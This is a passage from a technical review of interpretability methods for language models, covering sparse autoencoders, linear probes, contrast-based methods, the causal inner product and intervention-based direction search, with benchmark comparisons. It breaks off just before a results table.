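Two studies from 2023 established sparse autoencoders as the usual tool. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They compared 150 directions from each dictionary with principal components, independent components, random directions and the neuron basis. They scored each direction by the correlation between its real activations and those that a language model predicted from a description of it, as Bills and colleagues had done for GPT-2's neurons.

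The autoencoder's entries scored clearly higher than every alternative in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. ICA, the best of the alternatives, scored about the same in layer 4, and there was little improvement in the final layer. Absolute scores were modest. The first five entries of the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

The ICA baseline was weak because its slow implementation limited it to about four million residual-stream activations, while the autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million. The comparison with PCA is fairer because PCA used as much data as the autoencoders. But each autoencoder entry also has a bias and a ReLU that remove weak activations, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether this explained the autoencoders' advantage and concluded that it did not.

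They also tested the directions by intervention. In Pythia-410M, they used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply the other person's name. They replaced the strengths of dictionary entries with those from a sentence with a different name, then measured how closely the model's output matched its output for that sentence. They needed to change fewer dictionary entries than principal components to get a similar match. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from the larger number of directions. This test is better evidence than the descriptions, though it covers only one task.

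Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model whose MLP block had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 entries most closely. One of the researchers rated the interpretability of samples from 162 neurons and dictionary entries, without knowing which were which. On a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0 and the median dictionary entry scored 12. The samples came from the whole range of activation strengths, which is a stricter test than using only the strongest activations.

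One entry responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the entry, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron was equivalent to the entry. The most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the entry's direction had substantial weights on 27 neurons.

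Nanda's replication suggests this is typical. About 4% of his entries closely matched a single neuron, and another 4% closely matched a group of two to ten. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

The main limitation of the second study is that neurons were the only baseline it took from the trained model. Bricken and colleagues did not score PCA or ICA in the same way. They also excluded 460 of the 4,096 entries because these activated less than once in a million tokens or never. O'Neill and colleagues mention earlier work on image networks in which k-means clustering, which amounts to sparse coding with one active entry, scored higher than autoencoders on measures of interpretability.

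### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes strengths too small. Suppose a feature has strength s, no other feature is active, and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. The autoencoder then minimises

(s − f)² + λf

and the minimum is at f = s − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature with strength 1 gets an estimate of 0.9, and any feature with strength 0.1 or less disappears. The error is systematic, so more data cannot remove it.

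TopK autoencoders avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest numbers from the encoder and set the others to zero. The researcher chooses the number of active entries directly instead of adjusting λ.

JumpReLU autoencoders address a related fault of ordinary ReLU, which can remove false readings only by lowering true ones. For example, a bias that removes a false reading of 0.6 also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.4. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each entry and leaves readings above it unchanged. A threshold of 0.7 would remove the false reading and keep the true one at 1.

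Dropping the L1 penalty also has the disadvantage that training no longer discourages entries that partly cancel each other. An activation vector of (1, 0) could come from one entry along (1, 0) at strength 1, or from entries along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 0.625, whose second coordinates cancel. The L1 penalty is 1 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, but TopK treats them as equally good if k allows two entries. Delisle and Tan found this pattern in TopK autoencoders for ten language models. In each model, between 38 and 106 entries jointly reconstructed the first principal component, which massive activations dominate. Removing one such entry upsets the cancellation, so the entry can look far more important than it is.

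### Dead entries

A dead entry never activates because ReLU gives it a strength of zero on every input. It therefore has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent does not change it. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the entries in a poorly tuned dictionary can be dead. In the dictionary with 4,096 entries, Bricken and colleagues found 168 that did not activate on any of 100 million tokens.

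A large dictionary can have so many dead entries that the rest are no longer overcomplete. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to MLP neurons, a dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons sometimes had fewer than half its entries active enough to study, which left fewer working entries than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues reduced the problem by restarting dead entries four times during training. They chose activation vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, set the dead entries to point in those directions, and gave the entries small encoder weights so they would not disturb the rest of the dictionary.

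### Splitting

When a dictionary grows, one entry can split into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues followed this for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for base64 text. The one with 4,096 had three:

- one responded mainly to letters
- one responded mainly to digits
- one responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

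The digit entry reflected how the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, which makes a single-digit token unlikely to come before another digit. The split therefore revealed a distinction that helps the model predict text. A dictionary with 16,384 entries had even more entries for base64.

Splitting is less useful when it produces long lists of special cases. One large dictionary had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts. The model may represent "the in physics" separately, because the words likely to follow it are not just a mixture of words that follow "the" and words common in physics. But the sparsity penalty would encourage such entries even if the model had no separate representation. In the running example, separate entries for A and B add 2 to the penalty when both are present. A single entry for the pair, along (1.08, −0.36), adds only 1.14,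 so including one would be worthwhile if the pair were common enough and the dictionary had room.

### Absorption

Absorption happens when a specific entry activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs that fit both. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because an entry for that word activates instead.

Suppose the network adds one vector for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. If the dictionary has an entry for each vector, the word "short" activates both, and the sparsity penalty (the sum of the activations) is 2. If the second entry instead points halfway between the two vectors, it can reconstruct "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41. The S entry is then inactive, so the penalty falls to 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact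 because the word "short" always starts with S.

The S entry now looks like a detector for words starting with S, but it has an exception that would never show up among its strongest activations. Limiting the number of active entries, as TopK does, doesn't prevent absorption, because absorption reduces that number from two to one. To detect absorption, researchers look for inputs where a linear probe for the general property responds but the general entry does not, then check whether another active entry points partly in the probe's direction.

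Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, address absorption and excessive splitting. They are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of the dictionary alone, then from a larger part, and so on up to the whole. The early entries must therefore reconstruct "short" without a specific entry from further down the list, which encourages them to stay general.

### How much performance reconstruction costs

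Even a dictionary with clear entries may leave out things that the model needs. Researchers measure this by replacing a layer's activation vectors with their reconstructions and running the rest of the model. A common score is

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "zeros" means setting the activation vectors to zero. For the dictionary with 4,096 entries, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss. A dictionary with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%.

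These percentages can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline, setting activations to zero, may damage a model severely. If the original loss were 2 and zeros raised it to 10, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.4 would score 95%, even though it would typically lower the probability of the correct next token by a third.

The rise in loss itself is easier to interpret. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstructing one layer of Pythia-70M raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a rise in loss of 0.47.

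Massive activations can cause part of the damage. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan reported that removing the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage to the model by up to 44%. But the original dictionaries also left 12% to 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained, and in most models the change reduced this error by less than 5%. Larger dictionaries might do better, since these were fairly small, with four times as many entries as dimensions and 64 active per token, and were trained on only five million tokens.

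Errors matter more when researchers replace many layers at once. Barez and colleagues describe an 18-layer model in which sparse dictionaries replaced every MLP block. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the prompts.

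## Directions from labelled examples

To find a direction for a named concept, researchers can collect inputs with and without it and look for a direction that separates the two groups of activation vectors. They then know from the start what the direction is meant to represent, whereas a sparse dictionary returns thousands of directions that they have to interpret afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used labelled examples to test whether properties such as syntactic category and sentence length could be extracted from a layer's activations. Different methods can still return different directions for the same concept.

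### Differences of means and linear probes

The simplest method takes the average activation vector of each group and subtracts one from the other:

d = average of h with the concept − average of h without it

In the running example with two features, suppose the concept is French text, feature A. The average activation on French texts is (0.8, 0.6) plus a tenth of B's writing direction, because 10% of them are about cooking. The average on the other texts is just a tenth of B's writing direction. Subtracting the averages cancels the cooking part, so d = (0.8, 0.6), which is A's writing direction.

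A linear probe instead learns to predict the label. In logistic regression, the usual choice, the predicted probability of the concept is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and training adjusts the weights w and the bias b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. In the running example, a straight line separates the French texts from the others, so w gradually turns towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. That direction is (0.96, 0.28), A's reading direction.

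The same direction comes from multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix C, as in the classical method of linear discriminant analysis:

C⁻¹d = (11.4, 3.32) = 11.9 × (0.96, 0.28)

Most probes are also trained with a penalty on large weights. When the penalty is very strong, w points along the difference of means instead, so a probe's direction can depend on a training setting unrelated to the network.

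### Filters and patterns

Because a probe learns a reading direction, its weights can mislead about where a feature is. Suppose the writing direction for French were (1, 0) and the one for cooking were (0.6, 0.8). French would not affect the second coordinate, but its reading direction would be (0.8, −0.6), which has a large negative weight there. That weight subtracts cooking's contribution to the first coordinate. Someone who assumed that large weights show where the network represents French would wrongly include the second coordinate, which responds only to cooking.

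Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014, calling the weights that extract a signal a filter and the way the signal appears in the measurements a pattern. Multiplying a filter w by the data's covariance matrix C converts it into a pattern. In the original running example, C × (0.96, 0.28) = 0.084 × (0.8, 0.6), which recovers A's writing direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders and treats the decoder's vectors as the features because the encoder's are filters.

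### When the labels carry a second feature

The difference of means recovered A's writing direction because cooking was equally common in both groups. Now suppose that the researcher's French texts come partly from a recipe site, so that 50% of them are about cooking, compared with 10% of the others. The cooking part no longer cancels:

d = (0.8, 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.28, −0.96) = (0.912, 0.216)

Adding this vector to an activation raises A by 1 and B by 0.4, so trying to make the text more French also makes it more about cooking. (The vector is close to A's reading direction only by coincidence.) Collecting more texts from the same sources would not remove the effect on B.

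Converting the probe's filter into a pattern does not help either, because the result is again proportional to (0.912, 0.216). The probe is still correct, since its output along (0.96, 0.28) does not depend on cooking, however often cooking occurs. But with more features than dimensions, or with noise, there may be no direction that reads French exactly, and a probe can then improve its predictions by using cooking as evidence of French.

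Researchers can avoid the problem by using matched pairs, such as a text and its translation. Both texts in a pair have the same topic, so the average difference is (0.8, 0.6) whatever share of the texts is about cooking. Real translations may also differ in other ways, such as length or formality, and the average difference then includes those.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to test whether an image classifier relies on a concept that people can recognise, for example whether it uses stripes to identify zebras. The test has four steps:

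1. Collect images of the concept and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate their activation vectors at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, on the concept's side.
3. For each image of a zebra, calculate whether a small step along this vector would raise the score for "zebra".
4. Report the share of zebra images for which it would.

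They repeated the test with different random images, to check that the result was not an accident of the images chosen.

The method goes further than an ordinary probe because it involves the model's output. But it uses a reading direction as if it were a writing direction. In the running example, the vector for French would be (0.96, 0.28), and a step along it also raises B. If a model's output depended only on cooking, a step along the French vector would still raise that output on every input, so French would score 100% even though the model ignores French. Using the difference of means in step 2 would avoid the error here if French and cooking were independent in the examples.

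### Principal components of contrasts

Another method applies PCA to the differences between pairs of activation vectors. If the two inputs in each pair differ only in whether they are French, every difference lies along (0.8, 0.6), so the first component is A's writing direction. The researcher has to vary the order within pairs or skip the centring step, because centring would otherwise subtract the difference that the method is meant to find.

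Some versions use random pairs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes one called linear artificial tomography, which rescales every difference to length 1 before PCA. If half the texts were French and 10% of each group were about cooking, this would give the direction (0.75, 0.67), about 5 degrees from A's writing direction. Real texts differ in many more ways, and the direction of greatest variation between random pairs may have little to do with the concept.

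PCA on the positive examples alone is riskier. All the French texts have A at strength 1, so they vary only in cooking. The table compares the directions for French under both sets of examples.

| Method | Cooking equally common in both groups | Cooking in 50% of French texts, 10% of others |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.912, 0.216) |
| Linear probe without a penalty | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96, 0.28) |
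| PCA on matched pairs | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| PCA on French texts only | (0.28, −0.96) | (0.28, −0.96) |

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrasting pairs can also replace labels. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in 2022 to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, without telling the method which statements are true. For each question, they wrote one version with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They subtracted the average activation vector from each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the word "yes", and trained a linear probe to minimise

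(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

where p_yes and p_no are the probe's outputs for the two versions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

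Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many other properties satisfy this criterion equally well, including any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Both terms of the criterion would then be exactly zero, as they would be for a perfect truth detector.

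A linear probe can only behave this way if the activation vectors contain a suitable direction, so the argument alone doesn't show that the method fails in practice. But Farquhar and colleagues also added one of two unrelated words at random to each prompt, and the probes often learned to distinguish the words instead of the answers. Contrast-consistent search finds a prominent property that flips between the two versions, and only outside evidence can establish that this property is truth. Even if a probe has found truth, we need outside evidence to tell which end of the direction is "true", because swapping the ends leaves a perfect score unchanged.

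### Why angles depend on the inner product

Researchers often compare directions by the angle between them, for example to check whether a probe and a difference of means agree. But angles depend on the basis. The earlier change of basis, which turned the running example's coordinates into A and B, left the network's behaviour unchanged, yet it reduced the angle between A's reading and writing directions from 21 degrees to zero, because both became (1, 0).

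*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) attributes this to the different ways the two kinds of direction transform. If a matrix M turns every activation vector h into Mh, a writing direction v becomes Mv, but a reading direction w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same measurements. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to treat them as the same kind of object.

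When a change of basis replaces each activation h with Mh, the difference of means d becomes Md, as it should. PCA directions generally don't transform this way, because stretching the space changes which direction has the most variance. A probe trained with a penalty on its weights has the same problem. In the residual stream, the network's rescaling steps mostly limit the changes of basis that preserve the network's computation to rotations, which also preserve angles. Attention modules compare vectors called queries and keys by their dot product, and any invertible matrix can be absorbed into the weights that produce them, so the angle between two query directions can change without changing what the model computes.

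Removing a feature raises the same issue. In a study that Yao and colleagues discuss, Arditi and colleagues used a difference of means to find a direction for refusal. They added the difference vector to activations, where its length matters, and also subtracted each activation's projection onto it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but they test different claims. Subtracting the projection uses the same vector for reading and writing. In the running example, subtracting the projection onto (0.8, 0.6) would remove French completely from texts that are not about cooking, but leave every cooking text with French at a strength of 0.35.

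### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and u · Qv is another for any suitable matrix Q. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) looks for a rule that reflects meaning. It first shows that a language model's probabilities stay the same if every token vector u becomes Mu and every final activation vector h becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀh, for any invertible matrix M, so training does not determine such a rule.

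They therefore add a principle: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be perpendicular. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word cannot make both changes at once. Let gᵢ be the direction in which token vectors change with concept i, such as the one from "king" to "queen". The derivation then has four steps:

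1. Take as many freely varying concepts as there are dimensions, with directions that form a basis. Put them in the columns of a matrix G and scale them to length 1 under the new rule. Since they are also perpendicular under it, GᵀQG is the identity matrix, and therefore Q⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The vector Qgᵢ has a dot product of 1 with gᵢ and 0 with every other concept's direction. Adding it to h therefore changes the odds for concept i alone, which makes it the concept's writing direction.
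3. Assume that the projections of a randomly chosen token vector onto two of these writing directions are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If S is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, it follows that GᵀQSQG has zeros everywhere off its diagonal.
4. Set the diagonal entries to 1. Then S = GGᵀ = Q⁻¹, so Q = S⁻¹.

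The last step is a choice, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because the argument does not determine the diagonal entries. The resulting rule, u · S⁻¹v, is the ordinary dot product after whitening the token vectors. It also converts a reading direction g into a writing direction S⁻¹g. Here S is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, whereas the matrix that turned A's writing direction into its reading direction was the covariance matrix of the activation vectors.

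A test of the rule on LLaMA-2 7B covered 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capital letters and pairs of languages. For each concept, the test averaged the differences between the two words in each pair, then checked whether the differences for pairs left out of the average pointed the same way. They lined up with the average far better than those of random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

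Under the new rule, most concepts that vary freely were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. The ordinary dot product gave fairly similar results in LLaMA-2, though the direction from frequent to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, only the new rule reflected meaning.

Adding the writing direction for male-to-female to the activation vector for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". The same addition changed the most likely next word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" to "woman".

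### Is everything perpendicular after whitening?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence, because whitening produces them for almost any concepts. It makes this argument against both this work and a later paper on hierarchies of concepts. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Real models have more tokens, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's residual stream, are still nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02.

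The experiments support this. After whitening, joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of randomly chosen objects were also nearly perpendicular, and so were categories in a model whose token vectors were random numbers.

The overlaps between related concepts are harder to dismiss, but some of them might come from shared words. If all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, "adding" minus "add" and "added" minus "add" would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "add". The interventions are not fully independent evidence either. In the last layer, the effect of adding the male-to-female direction on the log-odds of "King" against "king" is the inner product of the gender and capitalisation directions, so it is small whenever those are nearly perpendicular.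 The causal inner product is a consistent way to convert reading directions into writing directions, but these tests do not establish that its angles measure similarity of meaning.

The method also works only for concepts that single pairs of tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards.

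### AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared label-based methods with sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 labelled training examples, half of which contained it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples. For the detection test, it also wrote some difficult negative examples, in which a related word appeared in another sense.

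The detection score is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and whether it followed the instruction. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

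| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| PCA on random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

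The difference of means and the probe were equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. We should expect this if the difference of means finds writing directions and the probe finds reading directions. The equal detection scores are also consistent with this, because the score depends only on the order of the texts. In the running example, projecting onto A's writing direction gives the wrong strengths but still ranks every French text above every other text, which would earn a perfect score.

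Detection was fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. Most of the autoencoders' deficit in detection came from poor descriptions of their entries, because choosing the entry with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. This did not improve steering, where every method based on a single direction was far behind prompting. The best of these methods, with a score of 0.543, trains its direction partly by intervention.

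Jørgensen and Hansen revisited the steering result in May 2026. They matched autoencoder entries for Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these entries scored below prompting but close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 in AxBench.

This shows that some autoencoder entries steer much better than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which a good entry existed, whereas AxBench assigned the concepts in advance. Also, the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might too.

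### Autoencoder probes against ordinary probes

If dictionary entries correspond to the model's features, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled than one that uses the raw activation vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They built the autoencoder probes as in Liu and Han's sparse probing test, using the top 16 or 128 entries, and compared them with five standard methods applied to the activation vectors, including ordinary logistic regression.

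To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they picked the best method for each task on validation data, then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the available methods improved results on new data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. Adding the probes brought no meaningful gain with fewer examples or unbalanced classes. Ordinary logistic regression also did better on average than autoencoder probes when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

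An entry for "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage may have come from how the probes combine tokens. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use each entry's highest strength anywhere in the text, while the ordinary methods were still limited to the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods included an attention probe, which learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to score them.

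Later work mostly supports these results. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activation vectors built from known features. Linear probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, with a maximum of 1.) The probes had a large advantage because they trained on about two million examples labelled with the exact features.

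*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains why Gallifant and colleagues could still report good results for autoencoder features in classification. The studies differ in how they combine tokens, which features they select and what they compare those features with, so their results need not conflict.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the test with 113 tasks was the most reliable autoencoder benchmark he examined, although it did not separate variants of the same design well. Targeted probe perturbation, one of the tests Liu and Han used to compare ICA with autoencoders, did badly. When it removed 500 entries at a time, its scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. This weakens Liu and Han's comparison on that test.

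### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary entry that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe had learned the same shortcut. The researchers discovered this by looking at what activated the entry and the probe in other text, a check that is useful for any direction found from labelled examples.

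Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors have 3,584 entries, so a linear probe trained on 1,024 examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy is therefore meaningful only on new examples, and even then it can be misleading if the same words appear in the training and test sets.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. If a probe reached 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, its selectivity would be only 5 percentage points, and the 97% would be weak evidence that the activations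 represent parts of speech. In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, though about equally accurate on the real task.

Control tasks only partly solve this problem. They would not have exposed the punctuation shortcut, because random labels are not correlated with punctuation. They also do not test whether the model uses the information.

A good probe doesn't guarantee a consistent direction for writing a concept into the activations. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes between classes that a linear classifier can separate and concepts that have a single direction. Changing a text from English to French might move each activation vector across the same boundary, but in a different direction for each text. Researchers can check this with matched pairs by comparing each pair's activation difference with the others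 before averaging them.

The methods also find only concepts that someone has named, and the first probes of the Othello model did poorly because researchers had labelled the wrong concepts. Language models have made labelled examples cheap. Those in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 each, and Wu and colleagues released labelled data for 16,000 concepts. But they took the concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder entries, so the names depended on an unsupervised method.

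## Directions chosen by their effect on the model

A linear probe can score well along a direction that the model does not use, because the probe is trained only to predict labels correctly. Other methods evaluate a direction by how the model's output changes when the activation is changed along it. Some make this change during the search, and others estimate its effect from gradients.

### Interchange interventions

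Adding an arbitrary vector to an activation may create a vector that no input would produce, and the model's response may then reveal little about its normal behaviour. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes the new value from another run of the same model:

1. Run the model on one input, the source, and record its activation vector at some layer.
2. Run the model on another input, the base, as far as that layer.
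3. Copy one component of the source's activation vector into the base's.
4. Finish the run and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

The component can be a neuron, the whole vector or the projection onto a direction v of length 1. For a direction, the new activation is

h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

In the running example with two features, suppose the base is a cooking text that is not in French and the source is a French text about something else. Copying the projection onto A's reading direction, (0.96, 0.28), raises A from 0 to exactly 1 but also raises B from 1 to 1.35. Copying along A's writing direction, (0.8, 0.6), leaves B at 1 but raises A to 1.35. No direction sets both features to 1, because the formula uses v for both reading and writing. But if the later layers use only A, the reading direction passes the test perfectly.

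### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed a way to search for directions that pass this test. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

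h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. If the network stores p and q separately and then combines them, as hypothesized, copying p from a source input with p = q = 1 into a base input with p = 0 and q = 1 should change the output to "true".

| Activation | (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| source | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
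| base with the source's h₁ | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| base with the source's p, copied after undoing the rotation | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

Copying a single neuron fails, although the hypothesis is correct. Copying one coordinate succeeds once the axes turn by 20 degrees. In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so distributed alignment search learns it:

1. Write down a hypothesised algorithm with named intermediate variables.
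2. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, and start with a random rotation matrix R.
3. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would output for the base if one variable had its value from the source.
4. Multiply both activation vectors by R, copy the coordinates assigned to that variable, rotate back and finish the run.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted output more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
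6. Repeat with many pairs. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction.

The main test used a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if both pairs, (w, x) and (y, z), match or if neither does. Geiger and colleagues trained a small ReLU network that solved the task perfectly, then tested whether it first computes "w equals x" and "y equals z". With 16 neurons in the first layer and eight dimensions for each variable, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy. A search over groups of neurons reached 60%, against 50% by chance. With one dimension per variable, the learned rotation reached 88%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation.

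A subspace can score 100% and still represent something other than the variable researchers assign to it. In the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "vehicle", and it also scored 100%. But a second rotation split it into parts that represented the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%, which means the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored 51%, so that network does seem to represent equality itself.

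They also applied the method to untrained networks, which can't do the task. In small networks, it could not raise the accuracy above chance. The accuracy did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random network has many directions that the method can exploit.

The researcher still has to choose the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this choice by learning both the rotation and a mask that sets the size of each subspace.

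### Separating one attribute from the others

Copying the whole activation vector from a text about Tokyo into one about Paris might change the continent from Europe to Asia, but it would also change the language, the country and everything else. A direction for "continent" should change only the continent.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this requirement. Its prompts cover attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. For each attribute, the "cause" score is the share of interventions that change the attribute to the source's value. The "isolation" score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The final score is the average of the two.

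The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, on entities and on prompt templates that the methods had not seen in training.

| Method | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| Distributed alignment search, trained on cause alone | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Selected coordinates, trained on both scores | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Selected coordinates, trained on cause alone | 52.2% | 49.8% |
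| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would leave all the other attributes unchanged. Only the methods that trained on interventions clearly beat that score, most of them by a small margin.

The comparison puts the autoencoder at some disadvantage. Huang and colleagues selected its features with a classifier that predicts the attribute, so the features were not trained on interventions. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors also disturb the model, whereas a rotation loses no information.

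All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. This shared difficulty suggests that the model itself entangles the attributes in each pair. But all five methods look for coordinates or linear subspaces, so they could have missed a nonlinear separation.

### Rotations, principal components, dictionaries and coordinates

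A later benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives unsupervised methods more help. It uses interventions to train a mask over each set of candidates, whether principal components, autoencoder entries or plain coordinates. The mask determines which candidates to copy from the source. Only distributed alignment search could also use interventions to learn the directions themselves.

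The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The answer's position comes from multiple-choice science questions, the carried digit from two-digit addition, and the last three variables from RAVEL.

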